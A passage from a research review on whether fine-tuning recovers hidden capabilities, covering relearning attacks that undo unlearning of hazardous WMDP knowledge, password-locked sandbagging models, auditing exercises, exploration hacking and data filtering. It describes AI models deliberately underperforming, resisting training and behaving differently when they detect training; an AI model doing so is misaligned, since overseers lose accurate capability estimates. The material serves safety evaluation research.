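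Jain and colleagues then tested whether the original ability remained. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make a model count *a*s again. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could still identify the number of *a*s. Retraining on the original task restored the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of *b*-counting, and in about 3,000 steps when it had not. The comparison model, pretrained to count *b*s and then taught to count *a*s, needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate, so in the least favourable case prior ability reduced the number of steps by only about a third.

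They repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories. Some models learned to write plot twists and were then fine-tuned to avoid them, while a control model never saw a twist in pretraining. They then trained all the models to write twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for the control and for the two runs in which suppression had lowered this share to the control's starting level.

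| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

By step 3,000 the control has caught up, so only the first few hundred steps distinguish recovery from new learning. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the suppressed models lead by only two to four stories at step 30. The loss curves are better evidence, because the control never reached the loss that the suppressed models reached within 30 to 300 steps.

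These are toy models, so the wrapper account is still a hypothesis about large ones. Whether it holds also depends on the strength of the fine-tuning. In some of the counting experiments, a larger learning rate changed the underlying computation.

### Retraining on the forgotten text

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model, not just hide it. RMU, the method Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP (called CUT in an early version of the paper), pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text away from their original values while holding them steady on harmless text. Some of their evidence suggested that the removal was deep. Linear probes on the unlearned models did barely better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts defeated the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version.

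In Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning test, however, the unlearned knowledge came back. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that this test used the entire forget set, the texts that specify what the method should remove. Li and colleagues had chosen those texts for their relevance to the topics being tested, so the model could have learned some of the answers anew during fine-tuning. The test therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the weights after unlearning.

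### Testing on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that keeps the answers out of the training data. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from other knowledge, $\theta$ the trained weights, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If history had gone differently and the year were 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

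Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so the test approximates it. The developer trains the model to unlearn a set of facts that don't imply one another. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on some of them, the training set $T$, and measures accuracy on the rest, the held-out set $V$. Since $T$ contains no information about $V$, a rise in accuracy on $V$ should mean that those facts were still in the weights. Because unlearning was applied to both sets, training on $T$ can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, which raises accuracy on $V$ too.

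The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, three unlearning methods and three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. Each attack trained on 628 questions and tested on 157. The unlearning data were plain sentences, whereas the retraining and the test used multiple choice, so the test would also expose a method that hid the facts in one format only. Deeb and Roger summarise the outcome as a recovery rate:

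$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods, counting only unlearning runs in which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was meant to keep. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the dates, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the material meant to be kept to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

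They also checked that the test detects knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model invented birthdays, training only the first half of its layers until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they trained only the second half to hide some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented birthdays when they used ordinary unlearning on the whole model. RMU still hid the facts without removing them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods fell below 35%. The researchers suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to erase. If so, testing unlearning on facts fine-tuned into a model for the test will overstate how well the methods remove knowledge from pretraining.

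### Training on harmless text

An attacker who has none of the forgotten facts may still be able to recover them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning on loosely related public text can be enough, an effect they call benign relearning. For WMDP, they collected public articles on the topics of 15 questions, had a GPT model turn them into paragraphs of general background, and checked that no paragraph directly answered a test question. They then asked the models 70 questions without the answer options, and a language model graded each reply from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after low-rank unlearning by gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the forgotten text), and 5.2 after fine-tuning on the background paragraphs.

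Part of that rise may come from regained fluency. Gradient ascent can leave a model writing broken text, and the grader rewards relevant, well-formed replies, so a model that had only relearned to write fluent English would also score higher. Two of their other experiments are harder to explain that way because the model had to produce a particular string. In one, a model trained on text about other Harry Potter characters recovered the name "Hermione Granger", which the training text never mentioned. In the other, which used a set of questions about fictitious authors called TOFU, models recovered book titles that were absent from the retraining data. In both experiments, the success rate exceeded 70% after light unlearning and fell as unlearning went further.

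A smaller experiment suggests how this works. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", made it unlearn the lists, and then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced it again on all 100 test prompts. It did so on 23 prompts when the pair had appeared three times, and on none when it had appeared once. The researchers conclude that unlearning had suppressed the individual names but left the association between them.

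Li and colleagues had noticed a hint of this earlier. RMU uses harmless text to preserve the model's other abilities, and they had collected general biology and computing material for this purpose. They used Wikipedia text instead because RMU worked better when the harmless text was clearly different from the hazardous text and didn't help the model relearn what it was losing.

To measure how little text is enough to recover hidden capabilities, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from WMDP's retain set, the material that unlearning is meant to preserve. They tested models protected with RMU, NPO (another unlearning method), and DPO, which they used to train the model to refuse questions on the hazardous topics.

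| Protection | WMDP-Bio after protection | After ten harmless examples | Fraction recovered (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

The unprotected model scored 64.4%. MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points, so the attack did little damage to general ability. With 1,000 retain examples, recovery was complete for all three.

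For RMU, the increase amounts to about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. Ten passages chosen for not covering the hazardous topics cannot plausibly teach 400 such facts. Better exam technique can't explain the increase either, because always choosing the longest option scores only 46%. Łucki and colleagues call the passages unrelated, which is a little too strong, since the retain set includes general biology. In another experiment, which involved no training, they computed the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at each layer and removed that direction while the model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%. RMU's change to the model seems to have been about as shallow as the wrapper account predicts.

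### How related the text must be

Researchers disagree about what makes harmless text effective at recovering capabilities. The *BLUR* benchmark (2025) attributed it to topic, with closer topics giving stronger recovery. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) found a flaw in that comparison. The text sets differed in size, and each model trained for one pass through its set, so some models got more gradient steps than others. When each model got the same number of steps and was scored at its best step, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as text about the characters.

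Yoon and colleagues think sentence form matters more. They unlearned ten TOFU authors and then tried to recover the authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, and another contained questions about the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set recovered nothing, although its questions contained the names the model was supposed to produce. Retraining on the second set recovered names within a few steps.

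By contrast, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery on WMDP from a small number of forgotten or closely related samples, and none from irrelevant ones. The conflict may come partly from the scoring. Yoon and colleagues measured the filler's effect by word overlap with the original model's answers, which can rise when a damaged model resumes writing normal sentences. A multiple-choice test is less affected by this. *Beyond Forgetting* also reports that fine-tuning on samples from one WMDP subject restored knowledge of the other. This is a useful control because biology text doesn't teach cybersecurity, so the improvement must come from something already in the model.

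Failing to recover a capability by fine-tuning on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that the capability was removed. An auditor who tried only on-topic prose might miss a capability that fine-tuning on a few questions in the right form would recover.

### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

The most direct control is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts. Any gain in that model must come from new learning or from getting better at taking the test. *UNO* (2025) does this for image generators. It takes the unlearned model and a model trained only on the retained data, and retrains both for 50 steps on the same 20 forgotten images. In Deeb and Roger's version, which used their invented birthdays, a model that had seen none of the birthdays before the fine-tuning scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. Guessing could produce that score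 in the best of several rounds.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, ran this control on a multiple-choice version of TOFU, and the benchmark failed. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though it could not have stored the facts needed to answer them. The questions evidently contain regularities that help a model choose the right option. These would also help an unlearned model, and a tester without the control would count the gain as recovery. Tests that require an exact name or title, such as those of Hu and Yoon, are less vulnerable because a model can't pick the answer from a list.

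An optimised prompt can also give a model new information. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model to 53.9% by placing an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers it produced amount to about 1,430, so the string could in principle have supplied them. To show that this can happen in practice, they optimised a string on a copy of a small Llama model that had memorised the test. The string raised the ordinary model from 39.9% to 53.8% when placed before the questions. This was a favourable case for passing answers through a prompt, since the copy had memorised them all. Still, a high score under an optimised prompt is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the same score after fine-tuning on ten ordinary passages.

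### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 70% on a set of held-out four-option questions before unlearning and 27% after it. Testers then retrain three models on the facts those questions don't cover: the original model, the unlearned model, and a model that never learned the facts. The original model reaches 72%. The table shows five possible outcomes for the other two. All the numbers are invented.

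| Case | Unlearned model, retrained | Never-trained model, retrained | Deeb and Roger's recovery rate | Rate corrected for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 28% | 92% | 86% |
| B | 30% | 28% | 42% | 5% |
| C | 55% | 54% | 76% | 6% |
| D | 60% | 45% | 83% | 56% |
| E | 27% | 45% | 38% | below 0 |

The last column subtracts the control's score from both parts of the fraction:

$$\frac{a_{\text{unlearned}}-a_{\text{control}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{control}}}$$

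Each $a$ is an accuracy after retraining. In case A, the unlearned model regains nearly everything while the control stays near chance, so unlearning had hidden the facts. In case B, almost nothing comes back, as we would expect if the facts had been removed. The uncorrected rate is still 42%, because guessing alone scores 25% on the test.

In case C, the unlearned model improved substantially, but the control improved just as much, so the retraining taught either the facts or how to do well on the test. Case D is a mixture of recovery and new learning. The correction separates them only roughly, because it assumes that both models benefit equally from whatever the training questions reveal. In case E, the unlearned model learned less than a model that never had the knowledge, which suggests damage.

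With 157 questions, two models scoring about 30% would have to differ by roughly 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the 2-point gap in case B is indistinguishable from zero. Deeb and Roger's main result still holds by a wide margin after the correction. If the original model had scored 72%, an 88% recovery rate would mean about 63% for the unlearned one, far above what guessing could produce.

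### Leaks between facts, damaged models and general skill

The held-out-fact test depends on the facts being independent, and real facts seldom are. Many WMDP questions draw on the same piece of information, so training a model on one can teach it the answer to another. To prevent this, Deeb and Roger filtered the biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 down to 785. In an early version of their birthday data, a few accidental duplicate names were enough to reverse a conclusion. With the duplicates, retraining recovered the birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer's question led them to fix the error, retraining mostly failed for two of the three methods.

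Low recovery can be misleading too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and the one unlearned with an adaptive variant regained 30. Some versions appeared to resist the attack only because unlearning had badly damaged the model, as in case E. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which uses the held-out-fact test, avoids comparing models with different starting scores. It saves every intermediate version during unlearning and compares pairs with nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten material. Even in these comparisons, less knowledge returned with the paper's proposed addition to an unlearning method than without it.

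The scoring method also affects how much capability seems to return. When Feng and colleagues used the standard scoring by letter, fine-tuning restored the original WMDP-Bio accuracy. Accuracy stayed below the original when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, particularly after NPO. Similarly, Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences on the same subject. A model that can pick the right option may still be unable to explain it, so multiple-choice recovery probably overstates what an attacker gets back.

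Failing to recover held-out facts does not prove that unlearning removed them. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts would leave the others hidden.

Recovery is hardest to tell apart from new learning when the capability is a general skill. Some WMDP cybersecurity questions require predicting the output of a piece of code, which a model can work out without having stored the answer. Training on similar questions improves this skill, so the model scores higher on new ones without recovering any facts. Deeb and Roger removed such questions and concede that their method can't test whether a model has lost an ability like programming, because nobody can divide it into independent halves. The remaining option for skills is the never-trained control, which usually requires pretraining a second model. The filtered models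 of O'Brien and colleagues are among the few such controls of a useful size.

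## Capabilities that a model withholds, and how many examples unlock them

Researchers who study sandbagging avoid the difficulty with general skills by hiding a capability themselves. They train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so they can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there. Then they fine-tune the model on prompts without the password and measure how much of the ability returns.

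The fine-tuner in these experiments represents a developer or an auditor, not an attacker. The runs are short, and good worked examples of the task (demonstrations) are scarcer than computation, so the experiments measure the number of demonstrations as well as the number of training steps.

### Building a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues start with a strong base model of about 7 billion parameters and a weaker one, in most cases with 1 billion. For most tasks, they fine-tune a copy of the strong model to make it as good at the task as they can. They then train the weak model to imitate good answers. It does this badly, but it at least attempts every problem. Finally, they take another copy of the strong base model and train it on two sets of answers:

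$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,y): y\sim\pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\;y): y\sim\pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ are the weak and strong ways of answering. The password, an ordinary English sentence, goes before and after the problem. The locked model answers about as well as the strong model when given the password, and about as badly as the weak model when the password is missing or wrong.

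To unlock the model, the researchers fine-tune it on problems they did not use to lock it, then test it on another set. They leave the password out of this training and use it only to measure the ceiling, which is the score that complete recovery would reach.

### One demonstration or several hundred

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | often one, for most of the ability |
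| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | often one, for most of the ability |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | a few, but the score stays below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | a few hundred |

GPT-4 supplied the demonstrations for coding and mathematics. Outside MMLU, going from 4 demonstrations to 512 improved performance only slightly. Greenblatt and colleagues got the best results by training on the same few examples for many epochs, so the number of training steps can exceed the number of demonstrations.

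They suggest that MMLU needs more examples because each one is less informative and easier to memorise. The answer to a four-option question is a single letter, which carries at most two bits of information, while a page of working contains hundreds of tokens, many of which differ from what the weak model would have written. Example counts from the two formats therefore aren't comparable. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an unlearned model's WMDP-Bio score with ten examples, but those were passages of text rather than single letters.

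The shortfall on explaining errors has a different cause. The demonstrations were correct, but the locked model probably couldn't imitate them well. When the researchers used the strong model's explanations instead, the score came very close to the ceiling.

On two of the four tasks, training for many epochs on a few of the weak model's answers also raised the score slightly, though by much less than good demonstrations did. Those answers contain little worth learning, so some of the gain must come from disrupting the lock.

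### Demonstrations from another subject

An auditor may have good demonstrations for only part of what a test covers. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning on 512 correct answers from a single area of mathematics or a single level of difficulty. Performance on the other problems recovered as fully as if the demonstrations had covered everything. When they locked one model on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of either also unlocked the other. On MMLU, how much of the recovery carried over varied by subject.

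Giving each subject its own password didn't prevent this, although those models were less well locked initially. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that answering correctly in general stays more prominent in the model than answering correctly in a single subject such as biology. In all these cases, the subject of the demonstrations was also locked, so training on them had a lock to remove.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can demonstrate

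When people can recognise a good answer but not write one, an auditor can still try reinforcement learning. In the version Greenblatt and colleagues call expert iteration, the locked model answers 640 problems and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. A program keeps the 64 best answers, breaking ties at random, and fine-tunes the model on them. Fifty rounds use 32,000 graded answers.

Suppose the locked model gets 1% of problems right. A round then produces about 6 correct answers. These make up about a tenth of the 64 answers the model trains on, which is ten times its own success rate, so the next round is likely to start from a better model. If the model instead gets only 1 problem in 100,000 right, the chance of even one correct answer is 0.6% in any round and about 27% over all fifty, so most runs would never produce a correct answer to reward.

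Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics, where Pythia-1B is so weak that a model imitating it rarely gets a right answer. It failed on models locked to produce random tokens, but demonstrations still unlocked those models with only slightly more data. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often gave a higher score in fewer steps.

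GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has the same weakness. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the rewards teach the model nothing. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, study models that could bring this about strategically, by avoiding good answers during training. The reward curve is flat in that case, but it is also flat when a model can't do the task.

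### Auditors who do not know which model is locked

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more ways of unlocking models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They put solved examples in the prompt, trained models not to refuse requests, and fine-tuned on demonstrations. According to Jang and colleagues, the fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

Real auditors wouldn't know whether a model is hiding a capability. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this situation in the exercise where auditors classified only one model in five correctly before they could train the models. A red team had made two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless a password was present. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of computer-security challenges. The other three models were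 benign, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

After the first phase, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, they had 80 person-hours and up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model. They used only one demonstration for each test they tried, hoping that a single example would teach a benign model very little. They trained on it for many epochs and kept the version with the largest gain. Cedar's scores rose above those the password produced, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

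They ran out of time to train Oak on a security challenge. Taylor and colleagues later trained it on one demonstration, which raised its score by 35 points. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so about 22 points of the gain from training came from something other than the ability the red team had hidden.

Benign models improved too, including one that gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the computer opponent was deterministic and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves. Keeping the best version also inflates every gain a little. The auditors therefore found it easier to unlock a sandbagging model than to prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know the highest score a model can reach has less need to distinguish sandbagging models from benign ones.

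Demonstrations from other tests helped only with Cedar. A single science example raised its score on the security challenges by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but left its security score unchanged, probably because Oak wasn't sandbagging on the reasoning test and the example had no sandbagging to undo. An auditor therefore needs a demonstration from the task on which the model underperforms.

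Training models not to refuse didn't raise the sandbaggers' scores at all, although it had worked in earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests. Such data can act as demonstrations, which may explain part of the earlier gains.

Some newer methods alter a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) unlocked models this way in the cases where its theory predicted success. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) needed about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagging runs. For the password-locked models, the honest runs used the password, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

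### Models that resist being trained

Greenblatt and colleagues locked their models by having them imitate a weaker one that still gave occasional good answers. Jang and colleagues trained models to follow a strategy of deliberately underperforming on coding and biology tests. Reinforcement learning recovered the hidden capabilities of the weakly locked models but failed on several of the more strongly locked ones. On a version of WMDP-Bio with a search tool, the locked model's accuracy fell even though the training rewarded correct answers.

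Fine-tuning on good solutions quickly reversed the effect. After ten steps, accuracy on the locked biology questions rose from 80% to 98%, the level an ordinary model reached through reinforcement learning. The coding models recovered in about 80 to 100 steps, even though a smaller model had written their training solutions and a filter had only removed the poor ones. The biology set contained 2,560 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how few are enough. Jang and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check and note that an auditor may not have complete, good solutions.

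More recent test models can also withstand some supervised fine-tuning. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold software vulnerabilities that its overseer would probably miss. The model still identified them in its private reasoning, so it hadn't lost the ability. It kept withholding them after short fine-tuning runs on unrelated conversations, including one style of training that the researchers had not prepared it for. The longest of these runs lasted 64 steps. The researchers rate the model's resistance to training as only partial and expect that stronger methods may succeed.

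Researchers built all these models to resist training. Jang and colleagues also checked whether the leading models of early 2026 would consider resisting on their own. When given enough information about their training, the models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back, though this is still far from carrying out such a plan through a whole training run.

### When the model is better than its demonstrators

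A model may be better at finding software vulnerabilities than almost anyone who could write demonstrations for it. Finke and colleagues cite a report that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, surpasses all but the most skilled humans at this task. Fine-tuning such a model on human demonstrations could stop it from underperforming, but could also teach it to make human mistakes.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied a small version of this problem by fine-tuning locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The fine-tuned models did better than Llama 7B, probably because they couldn't fully copy its errors. But they often stayed far below the ceiling, no matter how many demonstrations they were trained on. The researchers note that this weakens a safety evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

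*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combines weak demonstrations with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's news report on the work, *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the sandbagging model was gpt-oss-120b. Its weak supervisor was GPT-4o-mini, and its very weak supervisor was the even less capable Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tested it on mathematics, science and programming.

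| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on the very weak supervisor's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on the very weak supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. When the weak supervisor graded the answers, the model learned to write wrong answers that sounded convincing. When the grading relied on the ten verified answers, the model never produced a correct answer. Fine-tuning the model beforehand made it attempt the problems properly, so reinforcement learning could then reward good attempts.

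Training on the ten verified answers worked remarkably well, which suggests that an auditor may need very few demonstrations if they are certain to be correct. That certainty is possible in mathematics and programming, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone could produce ideal demonstrations for open-ended research. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* warns that future models may reason in unusual English, or in internal numbers instead of words, in which case nobody could write out the reasoning for them to copy.

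### Whether deliberately locked models are too easy

An auditor can apply the results of these experiments to real models only if real hidden capabilities resemble artificial ones. Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, and its makers have just trained it to perform the task well, so its good answers may be unusually easy to recover. The account of fine-tuning as a thin wrapper also implies that a lock added at the end of training should be easy to remove.

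They tested part of this objection on models with 18 million parameters that applied sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the lock from the start of training, and others learned it later through fine-tuning. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small, and this was a toy task.

Finke and colleagues argue that if a model is easy to unlock, that shows only that its lock was weak. Results from 2024 and 2026 support them. Reinforcement learning unlocked most of the 2024 models but failed on several of the 2026 models, which researchers had locked in other ways.

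Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviours that nobody deliberately locked in can be easier to bring out than new behaviours are to teach. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), fine-tuning 5% of the trainable parameters made Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, express emotional distress about as much as full fine-tuning did. Two control behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, required fine-tuning at least 25%. However, these behaviours are habits rather than skills, and the study measured the share of parameters trained, not the number of examples.

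"Natural" also covers very different cases. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results more informative about intentional sandbagging than about abilities that a model fails to show by accident, because good answers may be less prominent in the accidental case. But a model that fails by accident has no strategy for resisting training. The objection seems right about the number of demonstrations needed, since the figure of one comes from favourable conditions. It is a less convincing reason to expect fine-tuning to fail altogether, because correct demonstrations of the right task also unlocked the models that had withstood reinforcement learning.

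### When good demonstrations do not raise the score

When fine-tuning on demonstrations doesn't improve a model's performance, an auditor can conclude that the model lacks the ability only if the demonstrations were suitable for that model. The task of explaining errors shows that even correct answers can be hard for a model to imitate. Auditors can check for this by holding out some demonstrations and measuring whether the model's loss on them falls during training.

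The demonstrations must also be of the right kind for the task, and there must be enough of them. Oak would have passed an audit that trained it only on reasoning problems. Ten labelled multiple-choice questions would probably not have unlocked the MMLU model, so a WMDP-Bio score that doesn't rise after ten labels would be weak evidence that a model lacks hazardous biology knowledge.

A badly chosen learning rate can make any elicitation fail. As a positive control, the auditor can password-lock a similar model and run the same procedure on it. If that model stays locked, a flat score on the suspect model is uninformative. If it unlocks, the procedure works at least on an easy case.

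The test has to be large enough to detect an improvement. With 100 questions before training and 100 different ones after, it would usually miss a true gain of 10 points from a score near 50%.

A model that can tell training from deployment could answer well during training and go back to sandbagging later, so a successful training run proves little on its own. In the experiment with weak supervisors, The Decoder reports that recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science when the model could make this distinction. Both the training and the final test should therefore look like real use, so that the model can't tell them apart.

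The last premise is that fine-tuning would have exposed the ability if it existed. The more often that is true, the more a flat score should reassure the auditor. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model is hiding an ability, and fine-tuning raises the scores of 10% of models that hide nothing. A flat score then lowers that chance to about 2% if fine-tuning exposes 95% of hidden abilities, but only to 19% if it exposes half of them. Results on password-locked models support a rate near 95% for models of the same kind. No one has measured the rate for naturally hidden abilities, because researchers know of only a few examples.

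## Whether slow recovery shows that the knowledge is absent

If an auditor fine-tunes a model on hazardous text for thousands of steps and its score hardly rises, the model may still have the knowledge. The knowledge must be absent if models always relearn stored knowledge quickly and this model relearns slowly. But the first premise generalises from the suppressed models that researchers happen to have tested, and the second has been checked only for the attack protocols somebody tried on this model.

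Developers who filter their training data know from their records that the model never read the dangerous text, so they expect recovery to be slow. This is the reverse of inferring from slow recovery that the knowledge is absent. Either inference can fail while the other holds, so each needs its own evidence.

### The filtered models of Deep Ignorance

The best evidence that missing knowledge returns slowly comes from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data in two stages. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in the forget set that accompanies WMDP-Bio, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look. The rest could go to a small text classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which judged whether they dealt with the hazardous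 topics or only shared their vocabulary. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

Every model was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then trained in a final phase on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. The strict filter drops every flagged document in both phases without using the classifier, which removes 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. The weaker filter does the same in pretraining, but in the final phase it drops only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejects, which are 4.96% of the documents in that phase. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, to match the token count of an unfiltered model with the same architecture.

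With that unfiltered twin as the comparison, a difference in recovery speed between the models must come from the filtering or from chance in training. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the twin once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, though, so full recovery in their experiments means reaching a score well below that of the strongest open-weight models.

### Ten thousand steps of hazardous text

The main attack fine-tuned each model on two passes through the forget set, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs trained all the weights and two trained low-rank additions. A second attack used the same procedure on ordinary Wikipedia text. A third left the weights unchanged and added an optimised disturbance to the model's internal activations. The comparison models were unfiltered and used circuit breaking, which trains a model to redirect its activations on hazardous text, either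 alone or combined with latent adversarial training.

The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on hazardous text better than any of the protected models. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement at more than a factor of ten, since earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. A protected model did better only under the attack on activations, and only when the test was multiple choice. The same attack failed when the test scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack had taught the filtered models test-taking techniques.

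Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text provides the most direct evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge. It quickly undid circuit breaking in models known to have the knowledge, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

The evidence from hazardous text is weaker than it first appears because the published curves average over the four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs only put a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve. They also do not consider 10,000 steps a large number, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect the shortage of good hazardous text to be a greater obstacle than the number of steps.

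O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filtering by adding false biology to the final training phase. The false documents seemed to make models learn slightly more slowly during an attack, but often raised their WMDP-Bio scores before the attack. Because the documents contained no correct hazardous facts, the researchers suspect that they helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A model can apparently relearn more slowly without starting from a lower score.

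### What the filtered models can still do

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them if given them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

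They point out that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it directly, which limits how much such a model helps. The result also matters for recovery, because the filtered models kept their general knowledge and their ability to reason about an unfamiliar passage, and fine-tuning can build on both. Fine-tuning may therefore have much less to teach than the phrase "absent capability" suggests.

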